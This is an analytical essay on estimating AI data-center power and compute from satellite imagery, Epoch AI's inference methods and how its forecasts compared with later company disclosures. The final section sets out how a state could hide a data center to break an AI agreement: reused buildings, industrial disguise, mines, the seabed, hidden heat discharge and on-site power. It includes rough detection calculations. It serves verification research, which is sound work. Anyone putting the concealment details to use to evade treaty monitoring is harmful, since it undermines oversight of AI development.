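When nobody has disclosed the hardware, Epoch AI infers it from estimates of which company acquired which chips in each quarter. It assumes that a chip goes into use one quarter after its sale. A Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025 would therefore have Nvidia B200s, and a Google building that opened in the first quarter of 2026 would have a mix of v6e and v7 TPUs.

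This is reasonable for a company that buys huge numbers of one chip and installs them quickly, but less reliable for a particular building. If Microsoft had filled its building with H100s bought a year earlier, the computing capacity would be a little over half the inferred amount.

The inference can also become circular. Epoch's estimate of how many chips xAI owns comes from its analysis of xAI's data centers, so Epoch can't use that estimate to decide what those data centers contain. The ownership figures for Amazon are partly circular too. Epoch avoids this by using only the ownership data that has another source, but for xAI the main evidence is then the company's own statements.

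Koopmanschap and Barten report that the ownership data doesn't assign 4.5 million chips to a particular company. Of these, 1.12 million are in an undivided total for China, and 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. An analyst who finds a new building owned by someone in either group can estimate its power in the usual way but has little basis for deciding which chip to assume it contains.

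China is harder still, because its supply depends partly on stockpiles and smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, as follows:

- 750,000 of the Ascend 950PR, which uses a slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity
- 430,000 of the older 910C, with memory from a Samsung stockpile and from smuggling
- 320,000 of the 950DT, a quarter of them with smuggled memory

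They total 880,000 H100e, or just under 0.6 per chip. The division is based on estimates of how much memory Huawei could get from each source, so uncertainty about smuggling also makes the inference about a single building uncertain.

Smuggled chips would cause a larger error than smuggled parts. If Horinger's racks held GB200s instead of Ascends, and were as full as Epoch assumes, the campus would have about 156,000 H100e, nearly twice Epoch's figure. Its towers, generators and substation could look the same, and official sales records wouldn't list a smuggler's customer. There is no sign that Huawei has used smuggled chips, and it has an obvious reason to use the ones it designs. But analysts can't assume the same of an unknown Chinese cloud company when they estimate its compute.

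Buildings that mix types of hardware are hard to assess even with on-site access. An inspector could compare the metered power with the declared chips and look for a surplus, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this difficult when old and new chips share a building, or when AI chips share one with ordinary servers. A 100 MW building with GB200s and H100s could hold from 67,500 to 121,000 H100e, depending on how the owner divides the power. Ordinary servers would lower the figure further because they use power without adding H100e.

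### What floor area can't settle

A building's size is much easier to measure than its power, but it is an unreliable guide to how much computing the building holds, because the power of a rack has changed so much. A rack of ordinary servers uses around 10 kW. A rack of four of Nvidia's air-cooled H100 servers uses about 40 kW, a GB200 NVL72 rack about 130 kW, and the Rubin racks that Nvidia introduced in 2026 around 200 kW.

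A hypothetical building has 20,000 m² of floor, half of it for racks. If each rack needs 4 m², including its share of the aisles, the building has room for 2,500 racks. The last column gives the number of 2.7 MW chillers (the estimated size of those at Abilene) needed to remove the heat, not counting spares.

| Equipment | Power per rack | IT power of 2,500 racks | Chillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary servers | 10 kW | 25 MW | 10 |
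| Air-cooled H100 servers | 40 kW | 100 MW | 38 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 130 kW | 325 MW | 121 |
| Nvidia Rubin, 2026 | 200 kW | 500 MW | 186 |

Power varies by a factor of 20 for the same floor area. Few owners would come near the highest figures, because dense racks need more room for transformers, pumps and pipes. Fairwater in Wisconsin has 369 MW of IT power on 111,000 m² of floor, or 3.3 kW per square metre. At 140 kW per rack, that is one rack for every 42 m².

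Real sites still differ widely in power per square metre. Ajman's developer announced 100 MW on 100,000 m², or 1 kW per square metre. Koopmanschap and Barten work with a 10 MW facility on 2,000 m², or 5 kW per square metre. At that density Ajman would have 500 MW. Some of the difference arises because a published area can mean the floor space, the ground under the building or the whole plot. In its comparison of data-center campuses, Epoch AI included the substations beside Colossus, even though they might be on someone else's property, and left out power plants further away. Its outlines are approximate, and the land a campus occupies changes as builders use extra space temporarily or owners alter their plans.

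Cooling is a tighter limit than floor area because heat has to leave the building. An owner can't run 325 MW of computers with ten chillers but can leave floor space empty at little cost, so area is useful mainly for catching impossible results. An image that shows 38 chillers beside the invented building rules out both lower rows of the table, unless the analyst has missed other cooling.

Estimates of power and rack count are more informative together. The Federation of American Scientists proposes counting rack rows in images of the foundations, but this count doesn't give the power by itself, since each rack might use 10 or 200 kW. If the cooling equipment indicates 100 MW and the foundations have room for 2,500 racks, the average is 40 kW per rack, which is too much for ordinary servers and too little for a hall full of GB200s. If there is room for only 770 racks, the average is 130 kW,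 and GB200s are a good guess. This would be one of the few ways to learn something about the chips from images alone. It requires a sharp image from the few weeks when the floor was exposed, and it assumes that the owner filled the racks evenly.

Epoch AI already uses a coarser version of this comparison at Huawei's Horinger campus. The campus has three zones, and builders began clearing all of them in October 2023. Epoch AI treats only the West and South zones as AI data centers because the buildings in the North Zone don't have enough cooling for AI equipment.

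### Empty racks

A building can have all its cooling installed while its hall is half empty. For Horinger, Epoch therefore multiplies the number of chips the buildings could hold by 76%, the reported share of racks in use. That percentage covers the whole Horinger New Area, a district that includes other companies' data centers, so the share in Huawei's own halls could be higher or lower. The campus would have about 107,000 H100e if all its racks were in use, and about 53,000 if half were.

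The adjustment also explains part of Horinger's low ratio in the earlier table. With full racks, the ratio would be about 630 H100e per MW instead of 480, which is still only half that of the Nvidia sites.

Building 6, which Epoch expects to open in February 2028, should lower the ratio again. It can reportedly hold 100,000 of Huawei's AI chips, and Epoch assumes they will be Ascend 950DTs, each capable of 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second:

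100,000 × 76% = 76,000 chips

76,000 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) = 38,400 H100e

Epoch's projection for the campus rises by about the same amount, from 104,000 to 141,000 H100e, while its IT power rises by 135 MW. That is only about 280 H100e per MW for the new building, or 370 with full racks, even though its chips are newer than those in the other buildings. The power estimate may be too high, or the chip itself may be the reason. Epoch AI notes that Huawei reduced the two computing dies in each chip from about 665 to 400 mm² when it moved from the 910C to the 950, probably because smaller dies are less likely to have defects. Assuming that newer chips always provide more compute per megawatt would therefore overestimate this building's compute.

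### New chips in an old shell

Owners can also replace the chips after the building is finished, and they have reason to, since chips age much faster than buildings. Epoch AI assumes that each gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for the building, land and utility connections. An owner who refits a hall avoids paying most of the $12 billion again and doesn't have to wait for a new grid connection.

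Replacing the H100s in a 100 MW hall with GB200s would raise its computing capacity by almost 80%, from 67,500 to 121,000 H100e, without changing its heat output. The racks would need liquid cooling, but the pipes would be indoors and the existing outdoor chillers might suffice. Trucks would deliver thousands of servers and remove the old ones over weeks or months. A satellite might photograph some of the trucks, but data centers receive trucks for many reasons.

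Later upgrades could have a larger effect. Nvidia claims that its Rubin systems deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the generation that includes the GB200. If that figure holds, upgrading the hall would raise its compute from 121,000 to about 650,000 H100e. Vendors usually choose favourable tasks for such comparisons, and the gain in 8-bit arithmetic may well be smaller, but even if performance only doubled, an estimate based on the old chips would be half the true figure.

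The ratio of computing capacity to power can change greatly at a single site. Epoch AI expects Google's Omaha site to have 904,000 H100e on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, up from 199,000 on 237 MW. That is almost 4,500 H100e per additional megawatt, nearly four times the ratio at Colossus 2. Epoch must be assuming much more efficient chips in the new buildings, replacements in the old ones, or both. An analyst who estimated the site's power correctly from 2028 images but applied today's ratio would get 332,000 H100e, about a third of the forecast.

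### Memory, networks and bitcoin

H100e measures peak arithmetic but not memory, so even a correct figure leaves out much of what makes chips useful. The Ascend 950PR and 950DT have the same computing die and so the same H100e, but the DT can read its memory at 4 terabytes per second and the PR at 1.6, according to Epoch AI. Huawei intends the PR for the first stage of answering a user, when the model reads the question, and the DT for work that depends more on memory. Two buildings with equal H100e could therefore differ in speed by a factor of 2.5 on a task limited by how fast chips read memory.

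The network between the chips matters as much for training. Chips that train a model together must exchange large amounts of data, while chips that serve users mostly send out text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes using this difference as a safeguard, with inspectors allowing fast links within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow links between groups. The hall could then serve users efficiently but would be poorly suited to a large training run. It would look the same from above as a hall without the restriction.

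A network can also extend beyond one site, and the buildings that Epoch counts as one data center may not share a network. If developers get better at training across distant sites, they could use several unremarkable buildings instead of one enormous one, and the capacity of any single site would be a weaker guide to what its owner can train.

Finally, a site may not use its power for AI. Riot Platforms' bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, uses 700 MW, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. That would put it fourth on Epoch's list by power. At the GB200 ratio, 700 MW would mean about 850,000 H100e, but the mine's bitcoin machines provide no AI compute because they can perform only one kind of calculation. More often, the non-AI load is ordinary cloud computing. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim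 of between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, when few were built for AI.

### Pilz and Heim's objections

Pilz and Heim argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about chip quantity, chip type or power consumption. Their argument is strongest on chip type, where the best substitutes for seeing the chips are ownership records, company statements and the occasional picture of an open floor. The Federation of American Scientists defends images as evidence about equipment and capacity, but it hardly disagrees with Pilz and Heim on this point, since it recommends images for verifying construction "rather than for measuring compute or internal activities".

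Pilz and Heim's objection about quantity follows from their objection about type, and the formula shows how much not knowing the chip type widens the estimate. Suppose an analyst estimates 100 MW of IT power and the true value is within a factor of 1.4, as Epoch says it is four times out of five. If the chips are known to be GB200s, the site has between 86,000 and 169,000 H100e. If they could be either H100s or GB200s, the lower end falls to 48,000. The highest value is then 3.5 times the lowest, compared with about twice when the chip is known. That range is still narrow enough to distinguish a site of this size from one ten times larger, which makes the estimate more useful than their doubts might suggest, but it wouldn't show whether a country had exceeded a numerical limit by 50%.

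Across the sites in Epoch's database, one megawatt corresponds to anywhere from 480 to at least 1,350 H100e. Supporters of satellite monitoring sometimes overstate how closely power tracks compute. Wasil and colleagues, for example, write of a "direct relationship between energy consumption and FLOPS" (the number of calculations), which is fair for a given chip at a given workload but not across sites.

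Scher and Thiergart accept a version of the objection in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, so they recommend that governments track chips from the factory instead of relying on finding the buildings. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips and the memory they need, so inspectors could record each chip's model and destination before it entered a data center. This would make satellite images easier to interpret. An analyst who knew that a building was supposed to contain 50,000 GB200s could calculate that it needed about 104 MW of IT power, then check whether the cooling equipment outside was enough for 104 MW or for 300 MW.

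## How the estimates compare with later disclosures

Companies eventually disclose the size of some data centers, usually to investors or customers, and outside analysts can then check their estimates. The test is fair only if the analyst published the estimate before the disclosure, both figures measure the same quantity, and the disclosure does not repeat something the analyst had already used.

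Few comparisons meet all of these conditions. For example, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists 239 MW of IT power for the first phase of xAI's second Memphis site. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, gave "approximately 210 megawatts of compute power" for that phase in a filing to investors. Epoch interprets this as server power. Multiplying it by 1.14, Epoch's usual factor for other IT equipment, gives 239 MW, so the figures almost certainly agree because Epoch calculated its own from SpaceX's.

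A company's figure can also cover more sites than the estimate it is compared with. In October 2025 Amazon announced that Anthropic's Claude was running on a million Trainium 2 chips, but Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that the project covered three states. Less than two weeks earlier, the head of Amazon Web Services had put the number in Indiana at about 500,000, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026). An analyst who compared an estimate of 500,000 chips for the New Carlisle, Indiana, site with the million would wrongly conclude that the estimate was too low by half.

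### Epoch's own error figures

Epoch AI found the true cooling capacity in two cases, and describes its cooling model's estimates for them as "near-perfect". Where Epoch had another reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value. Epoch also expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

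Two cases are very few, and the 77–118% range has a more serious weakness because Epoch tuned the model partly on the same reference data. The largest error was higher before the tuning. Suppose a model gives 60%, 75% and 90% of the true value at three sites. Multiplying its results by 1.33 changes these to 80%, 100% and 120%, which cuts the largest error from 40% to 20%. But at a fourth site where the original model was exactly right, the tuned one would be 33% too high. A fairer test would tune the model on some sites and report its errors on others.

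Epoch AI's older description gives the largest disagreement as a factor of 1.5, and 77% corresponds to a factor of 1.3. Some of the improvement may be real, since Epoch also made changes on theoretical grounds. But some of the reference values are estimates too. Calculating power from a chip count requires assuming how much power the rest of the equipment uses, so two models can agree even when both are wrong.

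The 80% figure is more cautious than the reference cases, which were all within a factor of 1.3. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 95% of estimates should be within a factor of about 1.7. A site listed at 100 MW would then very probably have between 60 and 170 MW.

### Six figures for Abilene

Epoch's six figures for Abilene ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building. Epoch settled on 147 MW, which is 105 MW of IT power multiplied by a peak PUE of 1.4.

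On 10 September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that the customer now had six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW. That is 103 MW per building, so Epoch's estimate was 2% too high. Even the highest of the six figures would have given 136 MW per building, which is 32% too high but within a factor of 1.4.

However, this was hardly a blind test. Epoch AI notes that Crusoe, the site's developer, had already reported 103 MW per building. Crusoe had also disclosed that each building would hold 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, according to Epoch AI. The chip formula then gives:

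50,000 × 1,200 W × 1.74 = 104 MW of IT power

104 × 1.4 = 146 MW of facility power

Anyone could have reached Epoch's figure from that disclosure without looking at a picture.

Epoch did much worse at judging how many buildings were running. In April 2026 its timeline showed four buildings operating from the first of the month, with about 420 MW of IT power. On 22 April Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which meant only two buildings. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that Epoch then moved the second pair's start date to late May. That was probably still too early, since Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026), citing a Crusoe press release, reported that buildings 3 and 4 were not online in June.

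In the autumn, the database understated the site's capacity. It listed 421 MW until 28 October, seven weeks after Oracle had announced 618 MW, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026). The listed capacity was about twice the true figure in April and a third below it in September. Both errors exceed a factor of 1.4, although the estimate for each building was nearly right throughout.

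### The two Colossus sites

The range of about 200 to 500 MW that the Federation of American Scientists cited for the first Colossus site contains the published figure of 300 MW. But the top of the range is 2.5 times the bottom. A range that wide is likely to contain the right figure, so the match is only weak evidence that the method is accurate.

It is also unclear whether the 300 MW refers to facility power or IT power. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* lists 300 MW of grid power at the site. If that is the limit on facility power, a peak PUE of 1.4 leaves about 214 MW for IT equipment. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all of the site's computing capacity, which it described as more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) presumes that Anthropic meant IT power, and lists 340 MW.

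Epoch's estimate is at most 13% too high if Epoch has interpreted Anthropic correctly, but 59% too high if the site can get only 300 MW. Epoch's higher figure is possible, because Cleanview also lists 198 MW of generators there. The estimate relies largely on chip counts Musk had published, which total 230,000, so the close match with Anthropic's GPU count mainly shows that the company's statements are consistent.

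Colossus 2 provided a better test. In January 2026 Musk claimed that the site had reached 1 GW. Epoch replied that the site lacked the cooling to run 550,000 Blackwell GPUs at full power, even in winter, and was unlikely to reach 1 GW before May. The cooling equipment could handle only about 350 MW, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026). Epoch's chip formula gives about 1,150 MW of IT power for 550,000 of these GPUs.

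SpaceX's later filing supports Epoch's estimate. It describes a first cluster of 110,000 processors, a second of the same size and an expansion of at least 220,000 more, for a total of at least 440,000. Epoch dates the second cluster to April, so the site would have had only 239 MW of IT power in January. That date is an inference, but even with the whole expansion included, the minimum total is below Musk's figure of 550,000. Epoch made its estimate before the filing, and the company had no obvious reason to understate its capacity to investors.

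Epoch also estimated the IT power of the June expansion by counting equipment. Its count of cooling equipment gave about 850 MW and its count of power equipment about 900 MW, which are 10% and 5% below the 946 MW implied by the filing. Cleanview's total of about 1,300 MW of generation at Colossus 2 would support 929 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4. These figures agree well, but Epoch uses the filing as its main evidence and doesn't show that it made the equipment-based estimates first.

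### Five forecasts for 2026

When it opened its database on 4 November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that five sites would probably pass 1 GW of facility power in 2026. Its late-2026 timelines give IT power instead, which the table converts to facility power using Epoch's default peak PUE of 1.2 for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta and 1.4 for xAI and Oracle. The figures for Microsoft's Fayetteville site, now called Fairwater Atlanta, come from Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026), and those for Meta's Prometheus site come from its *Meta Prometheus* (2026).

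| Site | Forecast month for 1 GW | Facility power at the end of that month | Date of passing 1 GW in the later timeline | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 751 MW | March 2026 (1,092 MW) | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 335 MW | June 2026 (1,324 MW) | 4 months |
| Microsoft Fayetteville | March 2026 | 385 MW | Not expected (763 MW since June) | – |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | 442 MW | July 2027 (1,042 MW) | 14 months |
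| Abilene | July 2026 | 577 MW | November 2026 (1,154 MW) | 4 months |

All five forecasts were too early. At the end of the month when each site was due to reach a gigawatt, its power was 25% to 67% below that level. On average, the sites had about half the forecast power. If forecasts were equally likely to be too early or too late and the sites were independent, all five would be too early only 3% of the time.

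The choice of PUE doesn't change much. At a PUE of 1.4, Prometheus would pass 1 GW in January 2027 instead of July, and Fayetteville would still have only 890 MW. Epoch had called Fayetteville "borderline" in November 2025, which makes that miss less serious. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, but Epoch doesn't know whether Microsoft will be the tenant.

Epoch seems to have relied too much on company schedules. Clearing for Colossus 2 began at the end of February 2025, and xAI projected a 12-month build, which matches the forecast of February 2026. The site took up to 15 and a half months, which is still very fast for a gigawatt data center. Delays are also common among smaller projects. Axios, citing Sightline Climate's data, reported that more than a quarter of 110 data centers due in 2025 were late.

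Most of the outcomes in the table are themselves Epoch's estimates. Epoch inferred the March date for New Carlisle from how long earlier buildings there had taken, so a two-month delay is within the uncertainty. Only Colossus 2 and Abilene have recent company figures for power, and at Abilene the figures only go up to 618 MW, or 865 MW of facility power.

The November date for Abilene's last two buildings is doubtful. Epoch reasoned that Building 8 looked in March as Building 3 had looked the previous September, and assumed that Building 3 opened seven months later, in April. Epoch now dates that opening to late May, which moves Building 8 to the second half of November. If Building 3 started running in June or later, as Crusoe's press release suggests, Building 8 could easily slip into December or later. Abilene may therefore still be below 1 GW.

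### Why Prometheus was so far off

Part of the delay at Meta's Prometheus site comes from a change in what Epoch counted. In April 2026, Epoch stopped counting five older data centers and a tent after an industry expert explained that they did not hold the AI chips it had assumed. This cut the site's projected computing capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e.

The other problem was the power supply. A June 2026 table from Epoch AI listed Prometheus as the world's most powerful AI data center from 28 May, with 760,000 H100e. Epoch's current timeline puts it at 419,000 on that date, well below New Carlisle's 686,000. Several of Meta's tents looked structurally complete in May, but the two 200 MW gas plants meant to supply them were unfinished. Cleanview listed both as under construction and due in the third quarter.

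An infrared drone video from 31 August showed which tents were running. At the southern gas plant, turbines with 139 MW of capacity were operating, or 69% of the plant's total. Four of the six tents it supplies (67%) had roof vents that were bright in the infrared. The two shares are close, which makes both readings more credible. Epoch put the site at 471 MW of IT power, whereas its September table had listed 562 MW from the start of August.

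Some forecasts from November 2025 were more accurate. Epoch expected the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to open in March 2026, and workers began bringing equipment online there in April. The forecast for full completion has slipped from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), although Microsoft has changed its plans in the meantime.

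Epoch also predicted that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful site of 2026, with 1.4 million H100e. The site has ranked first by computing capacity since June, with 1.1 million. Epoch has since raised its estimate of the site's IT power from 946 to 1,246 MW, which puts it ahead of New Carlisle by power as well. With the same mix of chips, the site would have about 1.46 million H100e, 5% above the forecast.

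Forecasts made shortly before an expected date can still be far off. The June table gave 1 July as the date Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million H100e, about two weeks later than the date Epoch AI now gives. It also gave 15 June as the opening date for the first building at Goodnight, in Texas, but by September Epoch had moved that to 15 December. The Goodnight forecast was made days before the expected opening and was off by at least six months, probably because nobody had checked the site recently.

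### Different trackers, different rankings

Two trackers can agree about every building and still rank sites differently. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) compared Epoch's database with a ranking by SemiAnalysis, whose paid model covers 5,000 facilities. Epoch expected New Carlisle to be the first site to reach 1 GW, but SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth and gave the top two places to Google's clusters around Omaha and around Columbus, Ohio.

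SemiAnalysis counts several campuses as one "AI supercomputer" if fast links let them train a model together. Epoch normally separates sites more than about 10 km apart. Its September table lists Google's New Albany, Columbus and Lancaster sites at 339, 216 and 137 MW of IT power in January 2026. Together they have 692 MW, more than New Carlisle's 626 MW at the time, so grouping alone ranks them above it.

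Epoch's figures for Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs (East) add up to 553 MW, less than New Carlisle, so the same sum doesn't explain Omaha's position. SemiAnalysis probably includes older cloud buildings that Epoch leaves out. SemiAnalysis estimated that the Columbus cluster had over 1 GW, with about 500 MW for AI. Epoch's 692 MW for the cluster is nearly 1.4 times that AI figure, so the two may also disagree about how much of Google's equipment does AI work.

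SemiAnalysis's accuracy is harder to assess because its forecasts aren't public. SemiAnalysis says it identified delays at Core Scientific's sites before CoreWeave reported its third-quarter results. It also says it "successfully predicted" that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026. That prediction matches CoreWeave's own guidance, but the year isn't over, so neither forecast can be confirmed yet.

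### Sites without public permits

The estimates may not be as accurate in countries that publish less as they have been in the United States. Cooling towers remove heat the same way in China, so the cooling model should still give a rough figure for a finished building there if the analyst identifies the equipment correctly. But Epoch does not yet have a Chinese disclosure like Oracle's investor call to check its figures against, and it was company statements and drone flights that revealed the timing errors at Abilene and Prometheus.

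The best available evidence for Huawei's Horinger campus is how much Epoch AI has changed its own estimates. The September table, which cites a Chinese news article for the site, listed 150 MW of IT power from February 2026 and 242 MW from July. By November, Epoch had studied each building separately and estimated the campus at 170 MW. Its new timeline has 42 MW running in March and 87 MW in July, so the old figures were 3.6 and 2.8 times as high.

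These are revisions, and the new figures could also be wrong. But the two estimates for March are 42 and 150 MW, so whatever the true value, at least one must be off by a factor of 1.9 or more. The April correction at Abilene was also about twofold, but there Oracle's post exposed the mistake within three weeks.

Computing capacity is even less certain, because images cannot show which mix of chips a site uses. On 1 November Epoch raised its estimate for another Huawei site, at Wuhu, from 76,000 to 97,000 H100e. Five days later it cut the estimate to 53,000 after replacing most of the assumed Ascend 910C chips with other models, including 83,600 of Nvidia's much slower H20. Its power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW.

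Analysts could measure how much they depend on permits and disclosures by running a blind trial on several American sites. One team would estimate each site's power from images alone, without knowing the owner, and publish the results before comparing them with company figures. Epoch's validation doesn't include such a trial, and its factor of 1.4 applies to estimates made with all the evidence it could find.

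## Camouflage, underground sites and reused buildings

The owners of the sites in these comparisons had little reason to hide them, but a government breaking an AI agreement would have reason to, even if the agreement banned deliberate concealment as Cold War arms treaties did. A hidden site of 100,000 H100e, about a tenth the size of Abilene, is often used as an example in published assessments. With H100 chips, it would need about 150 MW, according to Teague and colleagues. With GB200s, it would need about 83 MW at the ratio in the worked example.

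Any roof hides the computers, but heat, electricity, building materials and people still have to pass in or out. Each form of concealment hides some of these better than others.

| Form of concealment | Signs that weaken | Signs that remain | Cost in scale and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused building | Cleared land, foundations, steel frame | New cooling and power equipment | Low, and it saves months of construction |
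| Disguise as a factory | Deliveries, staff, construction | Heat, power use, goods traffic that doesn't fit | Some extra cost and more people who know |
| Mine or tunnel | The building itself, daily work | Vents or water outlets, power supply, spoil from new digging | Months of excavation, or the limits of an existing cavity |
| Seabed | The computers, most of the heat signal | Shipyards, cable ships, repair trips | Very high, with only a few megawatts in operation so far |
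| Many small sites | Most overhead signs at each site | Chip purchases, technicians | Slower or more expensive training |

### An old factory with new equipment

Reusing a building hides little of a data center, as xAI's first Colossus site shows. The site is a former factory, so analysts had no cleared field or new steel frame to spot months ahead, and the roof still looked like a factory's. But the old 8 MW substation could supply less than 3% of the roughly 300 MW the data center came to need, so xAI had to add power and cooling equipment outdoors, where it was visible to satellites.

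An existing data center would be better cover, because its owner could replace ordinary servers with AI chips and barely change the exterior. The site's power and cooling would limit how many chips it could run.

### Getting rid of the heat

A 150 MW site would need about 70 fans, each six metres wide, to release its heat with dry coolers like Fairwater's, or about 20 with evaporative towers like Google's. An owner can put a screen over the fans, but it needs openings large enough for the same airflow, because a solid roof would trap the hot air.

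Amazon's fanless standard building is already harder to recognise than many disguised sites would be. A 150 MW site of this type would need about 4,700 square metres of air openings, based on the airflow estimated for Amazon's 50 MW building in Virginia. The openings would be in the walls, so an image taken from directly overhead would miss them.

The rock around an underground data center can't absorb 150 MW of heat for long. A tunnel wall kept 20°C warmer than the surrounding rock would lose only about 10 watts per square metre, averaged over the first year, and less after that. Losing 150 MW this way would take about 15 square kilometres of wall, or some 375 km of tunnel 10 m wide and 10 m high. The data center therefore has to send its heat to the surface in air or water.

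Pionen, a commercial data center in a former civil-defence bunker under Stockholm, opened with about 1.5 MW of cooling and uses fans to remove the heat. Norway's Lefdal Mine Datacenter, in a former olivine mine, uses cold water from the neighbouring fjord, and its operator has advertised room for more than 200 MW. That would be enough for a 100,000 H100e site, so size alone doesn't rule out a mine. Neither operator tried to keep its site secret, so these examples don't show how well an underground data center could be hidden.

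A much larger design has yet to be built. Salivio (2026), in *Renaissance unveils subterranean data centre design*, reported that a company called The Renaissance System wants to fit up to 1,000 MW of IT load within 30 acres, with fewer visible structures and no grid electricity or municipal water. The company's stated reasons for going underground include easier permitting and less noise. At full load, the IT equipment would produce about 8 kW of heat per square metre of land, eight times the power of direct sunlight. If dry air carried all of this heat away, the site would need about 500 fans 5.5 m wide, whose openings would cover a tenth of the plot and might still make the site obvious to a satellite.

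Heat can be easier to hide when it is released into water rather than air. A 150 MW site that warmed its cooling water by 10°C would discharge about 3.6 cubic metres per second. That water could still leave a warm patch in a thermal image if the outlet were at the surface of a calm lake. Satellites have tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant as far as 100 km from its outlet, but that plant has an electrical capacity of about 5,900 MW and releases its water at the surface.

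A data center on the seabed would spread its heat through the surrounding water. Teague and colleagues estimate the warming by dividing the heat by the amount of water that flows past:

warming = heat ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width × mixing depth)

For 200 MW, a cluster 100 m wide, a 10 m mixing depth and a slow current of 0.17 m/s, this gives about 0.3°C:

200,000,000 ÷ (4,000,000 × 0.17 × 100 × 10) = 0.29°C

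Sea surface temperature varies naturally by 0.3 to 0.5°C even in relatively stable waters, and coastal currents are usually faster than in this example. Teague and colleagues therefore consider thermal detection unlikely in open water. In calm, enclosed water, they calculate a rise of 0.7 to 2.4°C for 150 MW, which a satellite would have a better chance of detecting. These calculations are rough, and nobody has tested them on an underwater site of that size.

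### Supplying the power

A buried cable can carry electricity to a mine, but it has to start at a substation or power plant, where an analyst can look for new equipment even if nothing is visible at the mine. Working out who uses the power is harder. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* compares planned data centers with aluminium smelters that draw 1.2 and 1.6 GW, so a large power line in an industrial area is weak evidence of computing.

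The rest of the site should match its supposed industry. A real aluminum smelter receives alumina and ships out metal, so a "smelter" with a heavy power line, constant heat and hardly any freight would deserve a closer look. Teague and colleagues still think that disguising a data center as an ordinary industrial building would be easier than putting it underwater, because shipments and staff would attract little attention.

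Generating power on site avoids the grid connection but adds heat. A gas or diesel plant that turns 40% of its fuel energy into electricity burns 375 MW of fuel to supply 150 MW. All 375 MW ends up as heat, two and a half times what the computers release. Such a plant would need about 30 large tanker lorries of diesel a day or a gas pipeline.

A small nuclear reactor would need no regular fuel deliveries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the US has at least 100 naval reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. It judges that a state could secretly arrange hundreds of megawatts for training spread over several sites, though not easily. A reactor releases roughly twice as much waste heat as electricity, and a state that diverted one from its navy would have fewer ships at sea.

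### Tunnels, spoil and Kumchang-ri

Digging a new cavity leaves evidence that is hard to remove. Koopmanschap and Barten's example of a compact data center has a density of 5 kW per square metre. At that density, 150 MW of computers would take up 30,000 square metres. If the halls were 8 m high, workers would have to remove 240,000 cubic metres of rock. Rock takes up about 50% more space once broken, so the spoil would fill 360,000 cubic metres, or 24,000 lorry loads of 15 cubic metres each. In a heap 5 m high, it would cover about ten football pitches, or about 720 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image.

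Images can show an underground site's tunnel entrances, new roads and ventilation shafts. An analyst can estimate the volume of a spoil heap from its area and height, and divide by about 1.5 to get the volume of the cavity. But this method doesn't reveal what the cavity is for, and it fails if the owner uses an old mine or mixes the spoil with waste from a working mine.

In 1998, the amount of soil excavated at an underground site in Kumchang-ri, North Korea, led some American officials to believe that the site could hold a nuclear reactor or a plutonium extraction plant. They thought nearby dams and a pipeline could be part of a reactor's cooling system, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*. North Korea said the site was for storing food.

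Before any inspection, *North Korea's Underground Construction*, by former State Department official Quinones, argued that the country used underground sites for many purposes and that the United States should visit before drawing conclusions. North Korea initially demanded $300 million for access. It dropped the demand in March 1999, and the United States agreed to help it grow potatoes. The United States also continued to send large amounts of food, which it insisted was purely humanitarian, according to the Arms Control Association.

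A team of 14 Americans visited a suspect underground site in North Korea in May 1999 and found "a large, empty tunnel complex" with no equipment (Disarmament Diplomacy, *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea*, 1999). Most of the tunnels were still bare rock, and the US government concluded that their size and layout were unsuitable for a plutonium production reactor (FAS). A second team found the site unchanged a year later (U.S. State Department, *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility*, 2000).

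At Kumchang-ri in North Korea, analysts were right about a large excavation but wrong about its likely purpose. A visit didn't fully settle what North Korea had intended, because the State Department said construction had not reached the stage when relevant equipment would be expected. A tunnel for computers would be similarly ambiguous before they were installed. Once running, they would need a large power supply and an outlet for their heat, so an analyst who found neither after several years could reasonably conclude that the tunnel held no big AI data center. Before then, only people on the ground could check, and at Kumchang-ri it took five months to get from talks to a visit.

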